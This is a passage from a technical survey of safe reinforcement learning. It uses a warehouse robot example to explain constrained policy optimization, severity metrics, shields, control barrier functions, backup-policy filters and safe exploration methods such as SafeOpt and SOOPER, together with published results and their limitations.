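Ray and colleagues also note that an agent without a model of its environment or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, whatever update rule it uses.

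### Keeping policies away from the limit

The CPO update in the warehouse example ended at exactly one collision per shift, which leaves no room for error. If the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of such updates will exceed the limit. According to Milosevic and colleagues, CPO tends to overshoot because its estimates of the cost advantage are noisy and because the constraint has no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit.

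Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures distance, so that policies near the limit count as far away. Let m_k = d − J_C(π_k) be the current policy's margin, and m the new policy's margin. One version adds the following term, multiplied by a constant β, to the ordinary divergence:

m_k/m − 1 − ln( m_k/m ).

The term is zero if the margin doesn't change, and it grows without bound as m approaches zero. For a robot with 0.8 expected collisions and a limit of 1, moving to 0.9 adds 0.31 to the distance, moving to 0.98 adds 6.7, and reaching 1 would make the distance infinite. Any finite step limit therefore excludes every unsafe policy. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, a single update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin.

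If it started from a safe policy, an exact version of this update would never violate the constraint. But the exact update is impossible to compute because it needs the true expected costs of both the current policy and the new one, which has not yet run. C-TRPO uses estimates instead, and like CPO it needs a recovery step for policies that exceed the limit. In experiments, its violations were smaller than those of common alternatives, and its returns were competitive.

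Log-barrier methods build the margin into the objective instead. The agent maximizes

J(π) + μ ln( d − J_C(π) ),

where μ is a fixed weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d, so a policy that starts within the limit has a strong incentive to stay there. The price is a bias. With μ = 1, the robot that chooses between the two aisles would settle on 45% fast shifts, for 49 deliveries and 0.9 collisions, when the limit allows 50 deliveries and one collision. A smaller μ reduces the loss but lets the policy move closer to the limit, where a small estimation error is enough to cross it. Milosevic and colleagues proved that an idealized version of their own method has no such bias and converges to the best safe policy.

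### Results from 2026

Liu and colleagues address oscillation by giving the agent an example action to imitate. When the predicted cost of the policy's chosen action is too high, their method samples a few dozen nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted violation, and trains the policy towards it. The weight on this training signal does not fall when the policy meets the constraint again, so the correction resumes at full strength if the policy later violates it. The method affects only training and never replaces an action the robot is about to take.

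They tested it on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, again with a limit of 25. They trained five policies with each method and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation for CPO, for a Lagrangian version of the algorithm SAC, and for the same algorithm with the new training signal.

| Task | CPO | SAC, Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
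| Ant, speed limit | 35 ± 44 | 22 ± 33 | 7 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 30 ± 26 | 195 ± 389 | 0 ± 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 61 ± 87 | 17 ± 34 | 4 ± 7 |
| Walker, speed limit | 45 ± 88 | 27 ± 37 | 1.5 ± 3 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 1.7 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 4 | 0 ± 0 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 19 ± 41 | 21 ± 24 | 13 ± 17 |
| Car robot, reach goals | 30 ± 109 | 26 ± 26 | 13 ± 19 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 31 ± 36 | 27 ± 47 | 14 ± 20 |

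CPO's mean cost exceeds the limit on six of the eight tasks, and the Lagrangian method's exceeds it on four. SAC-SGPC stays below the limit on all eight and earns a higher return than CPO on each. However, CPO trained for only one to three million steps per task, compared with at least ten million in the 2019 tests, and Liu and colleagues note that it was still improving on several tasks.

The spread of the results matters as much as the means. On HalfCheetah, the Lagrangian method's figures are what one would expect if one of its five policies broke the speed limit on nearly all of its 1,000 steps and the other four almost never did. In that case, an operator who trains only one policy would get either a very safe robot or a very unsafe one. Even SAC-SGPC has standard deviations larger than its means on the three navigation tasks, so some episodes probably exceeded 25, which the constraint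 permits because it limits only the average.

### Rare severe failures and frequent mild ones

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected cost treats infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones. A robot that brushes a shelf eight separate times has the same cost as one that pushes into a shelf for eight steps in a row. They argue that the long violation is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it than from brief contacts, which show where the unsafe region begins.

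Eckel and colleagues propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each run in a batch of training runs, it divides the length of the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps by the length of the run. It keeps the largest result from each batch and averages these values over a stage of training. They report the average for the worst tenth of batches, to focus on the most dangerous exploration.

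One of their tests used a 50-step task in which the agent must approach a target at the centre of an unsafe region without entering the region. The cost limit was 5 per run. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Final cost per run | Cost per step during training | EMCC, last third of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 9.0 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CPO | 4.9 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
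| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 6.3 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| SAC with log barrier | 0 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| SAC limiting the worst half of runs | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The log-barrier method had the safest final policy and the lowest average cost in training, but in its worst late batches, the agent spent more than half of a run continuously inside the unsafe region. Neither the method's final cost nor its cost rate would have shown this.

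EMCC can also be misleading in the other direction. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty has the best score in the last column, but its agent violated the limit by going straight through the unsafe region to reach the target. The crossing took nine of the 50 steps, which gives a score of 0.18. A policy that violates the limit on every run can therefore look safer on this metric than one that seldom does. Duration is also only one kind of severity, since a collision in which the warehouse robot hits a person at full speed may last a single step.

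The method in the table's last row builds severity into the constraint by replacing the expected cost with the average cost of the worst runs, here the worst half. A stricter setting can distinguish the earlier policies A (one light collision on every shift) and B (100 strikes on one shift in a hundred). Over the worst 1% of shifts, their average costs are 1 and 100. Estimating the second figure takes far more data, because a hundred recorded shifts would include only about one from that worst 1%.

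## Checking each action before it is taken

Engineers can have a safety filter check each action and replace any that breaks a constraint, instead of limiting a policy's average cost. The filter makes even an untrained policy obey the constraint, provided it correctly identifies the actions that lead to harm.

### Braking distance

A filter must also block harmless-looking actions that make a later collision unavoidable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* studies a simple case, in which a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, and B the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. Stopping takes v²/2B metres, so the vehicle can avoid a collision only if

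d ≥ v²/2B.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 2.5 metres from a shelf, moving at 2 metres per second, and B is 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it is still safe. Its policy's next action is to hold this speed for another half second. This causes no collision but leaves the robot only 1.5 metres from the shelf, so even under full braking it will then hit the shelf at 1 metre per second. A filter that checks only for immediate collisions would allow this action, while one that checks the stopping distance would replace it. Braking at about 0.47 metres per second squared during that half second would be enough to keep the robot able to stop in time.

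*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) defines the general version of this boundary. The maximal safe set is the largest set of failure-free states that the agent can stay in forever if it chooses the right actions. An action is permissible if every state it could lead to is also in the set. The extended version (2025) proves that no fixed policy that starts outside the set is certain to avoid failure.

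### Shields computed from a model

When the number of states is finite, engineers can compute the permissible actions by working backwards from the collisions:

1. Mark every collision state as unsafe.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The unmarked states are the maximal safe set, and the remaining actions form a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a shield to leave every allowed action unchanged. If the agent's preferred action is not allowed, the paper's implementation takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value.

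This procedure requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. If the robot's wheels might slip at any junction, however rarely, the procedure could rule out almost every action. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions that carry a small chance of harm.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such shields in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, an opponent chased the agent. The shield assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent, so the agent did not have to learn evasion by being caught.

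### A risk budget for the whole run

Galesloot and colleagues' shield for offline data limits the risk of each step, but not the total risk over a whole shift. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) present a shield that limits the total risk by keeping the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a bound p for every policy the agent tries during training.

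The method first computes β(s), the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The algorithm computes a slight overestimate, because an underestimate would invalidate the guarantee.

The shield then gives the agent a risk budget q, which starts at p. At each step the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a new budget q(s′) to each possible next state. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

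Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

The first condition prevents the budget from rising on average. The second requires a budget of 1 in any unsafe state. A quantity that starts at p and never rises on average reaches 1 with probability at most p, so the agent's chance of failure is also at most p.

Suppose the robot's budget for a shift is 1%, and each crossing of the packing area carries a 1% chance of a collision. One crossing uses the whole budget, because the collision state needs a budget of 1 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If the robot crosses safely, its remaining budget is zero, so it must avoid all risk for the rest of the shift.

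Engineers must know the safety dynamics (the transition probabilities that affect whether the agent reaches an unsafe state), but they don't need to know the rewards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that with exact values of β, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the bound. The agent may still learn more slowly, because the budget makes the problem larger.

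The researchers tested the shield on a data-buffering task, several gridworlds and a version of Pac-Man, with bounds p between 0.1% and 5%. For Pac-Man, they left the coins out of the safety model because they do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. The model still had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent met the bound throughout training in every task. In the gridworlds it earned nearly the maximum reward, usually learning only slightly more slowly than an agent with no constraint. It learned much more slowly where the shortest route went through lava, since it had to find a bridge or a detour.

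CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO also appeared to learn the constraint, but they earned much less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these algorithms converge slowly when the safety requirement is strict. The comparison favours the shield because it received the safety dynamics in advance, while the other methods had to learn from experience, and because training lasted at most 500,000 steps, far fewer than the ten million or more in the Safety Gym tests.

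### Control barrier functions

Listing every state is impossible when speed and position vary continuously. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in the states where the filter must keep the robot and negative elsewhere. The filter requires every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k · h(s),

where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−kt), so it never becomes negative.

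For the braking robot, a suitable function is the spare stopping distance, h = d − v²/2B. Its rate of change under an acceleration a is −v(1 + a/B), so the inequality becomes

a ≤ B( kh/v − 1 ).

When the robot is 2.5 metres from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, h is 0.5. With k = 1 per second, the largest permissible acceleration is −0.75 metres per second squared, so the robot must brake at three-quarters of its full strength or more. At the same speed but 6 metres from the shelf, h is 4 and the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. When h reaches zero, only full braking is permissible. A larger k lets the robot brake later and harder.

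If a proposed action a₀ violates the inequality, the filter finds the nearest action that satisfies it:

minimize ‖a − a₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k · h(s).

In many machines, the state changes as F(s) + G(s)a, so the inequality is linear in the action. With a single constraint, and no limit on the size of the action, the solution has a closed form. Let w = G(s)ᵀ∇h(s), which measures how each component of the action affects h, and let e be the amount by which a₀ misses the inequality. The filter then outputs

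a = a₀ + e · w/‖w‖².

In the example, a₀ is 0, w is −2 and e is 1.5, which gives −0.75 as before. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a closed-form correction of this kind so that the filter doesn't need to run an optimization at every step.

Finding h is the difficult part. Setting h = d, the distance, does not work for this robot because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. The function h must also permit at least one action within the brakes' limits at every safe state.

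### Backup policies and learned critics

Another kind of filter relies on a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. It allows an action only if the backup could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. The filter can check this by simulating the action and the backup's response, or by using a learned function, called a critic, to predict the chance of failure.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proposed a method called SAILR that uses a critic. Let Q(s, a) be the predicted chance of failure if the robot takes action a and then follows the backup, and let Q(s, backup) be the chance if it follows the backup immediately. SAILR blocks an action when

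Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > z,

where z is a small allowance. Suppose braking now carries a 1% chance of a collision, and accelerating for one step before braking carries a 6% chance. The difference is 5 percentage points, so an allowance of 2 points would block the acceleration.

SAILR compares the risk of each action with that of the backup, so it does not intervene when the backup would be no safer. If a collision is certain whatever the robot does, the difference in risk is zero and SAILR allows any action. A filter that blocked every action with a high predicted risk would block all of them in that situation.

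When SAILR intervenes, the backup takes control of the real robot. The learning algorithm, however, receives a record in which the run ended at the blocked action with a penalty of 1. The policy therefore learns to avoid interventions, and the aim is to remove the filter after training. Wagener and colleagues proved that the final policy's chance of failure without the filter, discounted over time, is at most

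(the backup's predicted chance of failure) + (σ + z)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ measures how much the critic may understate risk in a single step, and ε is the policy's shortfall from the best possible result in the training problem. With γ = 0.99, a combined σ + z of only 0.001 adds up to 10 percentage points, so the critic must be very accurate for this guarantee to be useful.

In tests, SAILR trained a point robot that had to circle within a narrow zone and a simulated running robot that had to keep one of its links within a height range. The running robot had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training with SAILR than with CPO or a Lagrangian method, and it earned about as much reward as with CPO after the filter was removed. On the point robot, SAILR did better than the alternatives in both reward and safety.

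### Whether filtering harms learning

Filters are often thought to reduce performance. An agent cannot learn that a blocked action was worthwhile, and a policy that does not know about its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the robot jerk between the policy's commands and the filter's. Wagener and colleagues bound the possible loss for SAILR. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the final return falls short of any comparison policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted chance that the filter would interrupt the comparison policy during a run. If γ is 0.99 and P is 5%, the first term is 10, out of a maximum return of 100.

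Oh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently permissive filter causes no eventual loss. Their filter, written φ(s, a), leaves every permissible action unchanged and replaces every other action with a permissible one. The robot can therefore still take any permissible action by proposing it. If V is the value of the next state, then

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over permissible a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ].

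The left side describes learning with the filter, and the right side describes an agent restricted to safe actions from the start. The two problems have the same best return. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter if it still explores enough. It then approaches that return without ever leaving the maximal safe set.

The theorem requires that training start inside the maximal safe set, that the environment and the filter not change over time, and that rewards be bounded. The filter must also use the exact maximal safe set. A filter that keeps the robot two metres from people when one metre would be safe might keep it out of a useful aisle, and the theorem does not cover the resulting loss. The benchmark is the best policy that never fails, which may earn less reward than a policy that accepts some risk. The theorem also does not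 address how fast the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. The first filter relied on a learned critic. The second simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. The simulation filter had no violations in either task across five training runs. The critic filter made some errors but still had fewer violations than CPO or SAC. SAC's only safety measure here was to end the run after a violation.

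Both filtered agents achieved at least as high a return as unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation filter also learned faster and achieved a higher return, probably because it wasted less time on crashes, since high speed near the circle often leads into the wall. CPO eventually matched the filtered agents' return on the goal task but remained below the better filtered agent on the circle task.

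These results support the theorem, but the totals exclude any crashes during the training needed to build the filter. According to the extended version, the safety policy first trained for two million steps, while the comparison of violations covered only 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. CPO also used a smaller neural network than the other methods.

### How filters fail

A filter can approve unsafe actions if its model is wrong. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, while the filter's model still uses 1. At 2 metres a second, the stopping distance is 4 metres instead of 2. A robot that starts braking 2 metres from a shelf hits it at about 1.4 metres a second, even though every action passed the check.

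*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses cases where the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available. Another approach is to update the shield as data arrive, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* reports that safety then conflicts with exploration, because the agent may need data on actions the current shield forbids. Learned critics have a related weakness. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a neural network's safety guarantee holds only at the states where someone has checked it, and nobody can check every state in a continuous space.

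Sensor errors reduce the margin. If the distance reading may be wrong by 0.2 metres and the speed reading by 0.1 metres a second, the filter must treat a robot measured at 2.5 metres away and moving at 2 metres a second as if it were 2.3 metres away and moving at 2.1 metres a second. Its spare stopping distance then falls from 0.5 metres to less than 0.1. If the errors have no known maximum, the filter cannot guarantee that the robot will stop in time.

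*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* handles both noise and an unknown model. Its filter learns a model of how the system moves, estimates that model's uncertainty, and predicts the range of states that could follow a proposed action. It allows the action only if the backup policy could very probably return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The chance of failure over a run is at most the sum of the chances allowed at each step, so keeping the total to at most 1% over 10,000 steps means allowing a chance of at most one in a million at each step. Engineers must supply the backup policy and the safe region, and the guarantee applies only once the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

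Sometimes no safe action is left. If a person steps out from behind a shelf one metre in front of a robot moving at 2 metres a second, braking cannot prevent a collision. A filter that only permits or forbids actions would forbid every action, so engineers must also specify the least harmful response, such as full braking. They can avoid this situation by designing the filter for the possibility that someone may step out at any blind corner, but the robot must then slow down at every one.

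A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to the policy and filter together, so the policy alone may be unsafe. Wagener and colleagues saw this with a simple filter that checked only the running robot's predicted height after the next action. The filter prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the filter. This was probably because the filter blocked every action in some states, so the policy could not learn which one would avoid an intervention. A filter that planned several steps ahead did not have this problem.

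Frequent intervention by the shield is one sign that the controller depends on it. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers trained the policy and the shield as adversaries, and the shield was then active about 70% of the time. The paper instead trains the controller to satisfy the constraint on its own, and proves that an optimal controller of this kind would never trigger the shield.

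Computing the maximal safe set exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking problem has 10,000 states, but a problem with six variables has a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard method at six continuous variables. A warehouse robot near one person exceeds that limit, with four variables for the robot's position, heading and speed and four for the person's position and velocity. Oh and colleagues used 40 and 72 sensor readings in their experiments, so they needed approximate filters.

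### Filters compared with constrained optimization

The comparisons so far come from researchers who were proposing a filter. Sauer's (2025) master's thesis, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, instead compared existing methods from both groups. CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty represented constrained optimization. SEditor and SPICE represented filters. SEditor modifies unsafe actions with a second learned policy, and SPICE corrects them using a learned model of the environment. None of the methods received a model in advance. The table gives the average number of violations per training run, over five runs of each method. Each violation ended the episode.

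| Task | CPO | PPO, Lagrangian | SEditor | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car robot, reach goals | 3,078 | 6,134 | 4,905 | – |
| Point robot, reach goals | 2,992 | 5,873 | 4,699 | – |
| Point robot, reach goals (harder) | 4,357 | 16,326 | 5,482 | – |
| Point robot, push a box | 2,604 | 2,637 | 4,328 | – |
| Car racing | 1,439 | 31,280 | 778 | 47 |
| Drive around an obstacle | 1,140 | 61,343 | 2,056 | 29 |

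CPO had the fewest violations in the first four tasks, while SEditor often earned 20% to 30% more reward, and almost three times as much in the harder goal task. SPICE was by far the safest in the last two tasks, but it earned less reward than CPO and SEditor when driving around the obstacle. In car racing, SPICE learned only to keep away from the obstacle, and none of the methods finished the course. SPICE has no results in the first four tasks because its model-learning software could not handle their sensor data.

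Sauer concluded that neither group was clearly better. This is consistent with the results of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because their shield knew the safety dynamics, while a learned filter has to discover danger from experience, as CPO does, and makes mistakes while learning. The violation counts also reflect lenient limits, which allowed the methods to violate the constraint in up to 39.4% of episodes in the first four tasks. When Sauer lowered the limit to 10% in the point robot's easier goal task, only CPO met it, and at 1% neither CPO nor SEditor solved the task.

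The Lagrangian method's 61,343 violations in the obstacle task show how a reward can encourage unsafe behavior. The robot lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, and a crash ended the episode. Crashing early therefore lost the robot fewer points than driving around the obstacle, and the penalty on violations did not make up the difference. A filter with an accurate model would have blocked the crash regardless of the reward.

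Constrained optimization also depends heavily on its settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) varied how fast a Lagrangian baseline adjusts its penalty weight. At one cost limit on the paper's larger map, the average return fell from 0.607 at the slowest speed to 0.203 at a speed five times as high, and to zero at the fastest. Finding a good setting takes repeated training runs, and on a real warehouse floor each could involve collisions.

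## Exploring outward from a known safe set

A filter with an accurate model can identify safe actions before the agent takes any. Without such a model, the agent has to learn where the limits are while staying inside them. One family of methods maintains a safe set of states, settings or policies known to satisfy the constraints. The agent tries only members of this set and uses the results to add new ones.

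### Certifying one setting from another

SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm of this kind. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems where an agent repeatedly picks a setting x and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown function f(x). Every setting the agent tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. In the original version, f is also the quantity to maximize. Later versions allow several constraints separate from the objective.

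The user supplies a seed, which is a set of settings already known to be safe, and a number L that limits how fast f can change. Let ℓ(x) be a lower confidence bound on f(x). A new setting x′ is then safe if

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

for some x in the safe set.

Suppose engineers are tuning the warehouse robot's top speed and measuring its clearance from the shelves. At 1 metre per second, the clearance exceeds the required minimum by at least 0.6 metres. The clearance changes by at most 2 metres for each change of 1 metre per second in top speed. Every top speed within 0.6/2 = 0.3 metres per second of the current one is therefore safe, and the robot may try 1.3 metres per second.

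Each round of SafeOpt has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a statistical model that predicts f at every setting and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, which is small near settings already tried. The predictions give an upper and a lower confidence bound at each setting.
2. Add every setting that the rule above certifies to the safe set.
3. List the safe settings that might be the best, and the "expanders", whose upper bounds are high enough that a good result could certify something new.
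4. Try the listed setting with the widest confidence interval.

The expanders matter because a mediocre setting may be the only route to a much better one.

Suppose the robot's clearance really falls by 1 metre for each extra metre per second, so that all speeds up to 1.6 metres per second are safe. With exact measurements, the robot measures a margin of 0.3 metres in a trial at 1.3 and can certify speeds up to 1.45. Each further round halves the remaining gap to 1.6. If the robot can measure the margin only to within 0.1 metres, the expansion stops at 1.5, where the pessimistic margin is zero.

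Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial SafeOpt runs is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can reach this way. Their bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε². They tested SafeOpt on recommending movies and on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries.

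### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch directly to any setting it has certified as safe, but a robot exploring a building has to drive to each place. A loading bay at the bottom of a steep ramp may be safe to stand in, yet the robot will be stuck there if it cannot climb back up. It also should not go there if the only way in crosses a forklift lane.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore added two conditions. A state joins the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current safe set (reachability) and can get back through certified states (returnability).

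Gaussian processes make this slow because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of each state. Its algorithm, Colsafe-MDP, updates this average in constant time. It assumes a finite set of states, a safe seed, and a known L. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe or rewarding.

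In Colsafe-MDP, the agent first explores by heading for the most uncertain state from which the safe set might grow. Once the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the safe set, the agent switches to collecting reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state in either phase.

Averaging measurements from neighbouring states can bias the estimate by up to Lλ, and more data do not remove this error. With the settings from the paper's 400-state test, the confidence interval extends about 0.33 either side of the estimate after one nearby measurement and 0.12 after 25, but never less than 0.08. The error also weakens the guarantee on reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is at least 16, out of a maximum return of 100.

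In that test, on a random 20 × 20 grid, Colsafe-MDP earned about as much reward as SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian process method, and neither violated the constraint. The second test used a terrain model of Mars, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Colsafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. Colsafe-MDP's final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP's.

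Murali and colleagues also report that Colsafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states on the Mars grid, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. The first figure cannot be a count of distinct states, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. The version of SNO-MDP they used is also designed to stop expanding early. These problems make the difference in coverage less convincing than the difference in speed.

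### Certifying whole policies

Two other methods from 2026, by overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, handle continuous states and unknown dynamics. Both use CPO's update constraint, J_C(π) ≤ d, but try to satisfy it from the first run by starting with something safe.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, which engineers might train in a simulator or from recorded data. It must keep the expected cost within d under every model of the environment that is still plausible. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as

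(cost so far) + (pessimistic cost of this action followed by the cautious policy) < d,

and otherwise hands control to the cautious policy. Future costs carry the usual discount. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain.

Suppose the limit is three collisions per shift and the robot has had one. If the pessimistic estimate for taking a shortcut and then driving cautiously is 2.4 more collisions, the total is 3.4, so the robot follows the cautious policy instead. With more data, the estimate might fall to 1.5, and the robot could then try the shortcut.

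SOOPER plans new policies inside its learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only where it can do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to gather data that will enlarge the set of safe policies.

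Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy meets the cost limit. The average shortfall from the best safe policy also shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and known limits on how fast and how irregularly the dynamics can vary. It also assumes that, from any state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

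In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car driving around three tyres. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit.

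*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of M possible environments, drawn at random from a Gaussian process. A policy may run only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit in all M of them. If M is large enough, at least one sampled environment is probably very close to the real one, so the policy is safe in the real one too. As the agent collects data, the method trims the samples to fit it. To make the agent explore, the method requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, and it stops when no safe policy can meet that requirement.

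The paper's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but the number of samples it needs can be enormous. It requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −n(B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics may depart from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With n = 4 and δ = 0.05, even ignoring φ, M is about 9,000 for B = 2 and more than 200 trillion for B = 4. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples worked in practice.

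On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit at every stage and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. The method also improved a race car's driving over three training runs while keeping the kinetic energy lost in collisions within bounds, which permitted light contact.

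For the race cars, both teams used ensembles of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The theorems assume that the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence bounds, and nobody has proved that an ensemble's disagreement provides such bounds. The hardware results are encouraging, but the theorems' probability guarantees do not cover them.

### Seeds, gaps and smoothness

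All of these methods need prior knowledge, because an agent that cannot certify any state or policy as safe has no assurance that its first action will be safe. This knowledge may come from an existing policy, a simulator or recorded data. A safety test on recorded shifts could supply it, but the test's failure probability would then add to that of the exploration.

A safe region may also be out of reach. Suppose a robot's tall load sways dangerously at speeds between 1.6 and 1.8 metres per second, where the vibration of the wheels matches the load's natural frequency, but rides steadily at 2. A robot that starts at 1 and expands its safe set step by step will never try 2. SafeOpt's guarantee is relative only to the best setting it could reach, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly guarantees a near-optimal policy only among those connected to the starting set by a continuous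 path of safe policies. That method's safety margin can even disconnect two safe regions by closing off a narrow passage between them.

The smoothness assumption is harder to check. In the speed example, suppose the clearance actually falls by 3 metres for each extra metre per second, not the assumed 2. At 1.3 metres per second, the robot's margin is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 metres, so the first expansion is unsafe. But an engineer who sets L to 20 to be safe can certify only speeds within 0.03 metres per second of the starting point.

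SafeOpt's confidence intervals depend on a second such number, B, which limits how complicated f can be relative to the Gaussian process (technically, its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical intervals with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. One can see the temptation. The 2015 formula sets the half-width to √βₜ standard deviations, with

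βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ),

where γₜ measures how much t trials can reveal about f. With B = 1, γₜ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the interval at the tenth trial extends more than 200 standard deviations each way. Few settings would ever pass.

Fiedler and colleagues used newer, much tighter intervals that keep the guarantee but still need B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they typically know about a machine, and that experiments with an invalid value led to significant violations. It concludes that algorithms of this type cannot be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on B.

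Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a limit on the measurement noise. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as B. They instead estimate B from the data and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. Engineers may still find L easier to judge because it has a physical meaning, such as how much clearance is lost per unit of speed.

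SafeOpt is also hard to use in many dimensions because it searches a list of settings that grows with each extra dimension as quickly as the grids used to compute a maximal safe set. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant for moderately many dimensions that does not need the list.

### Irreversible errors and asking for help
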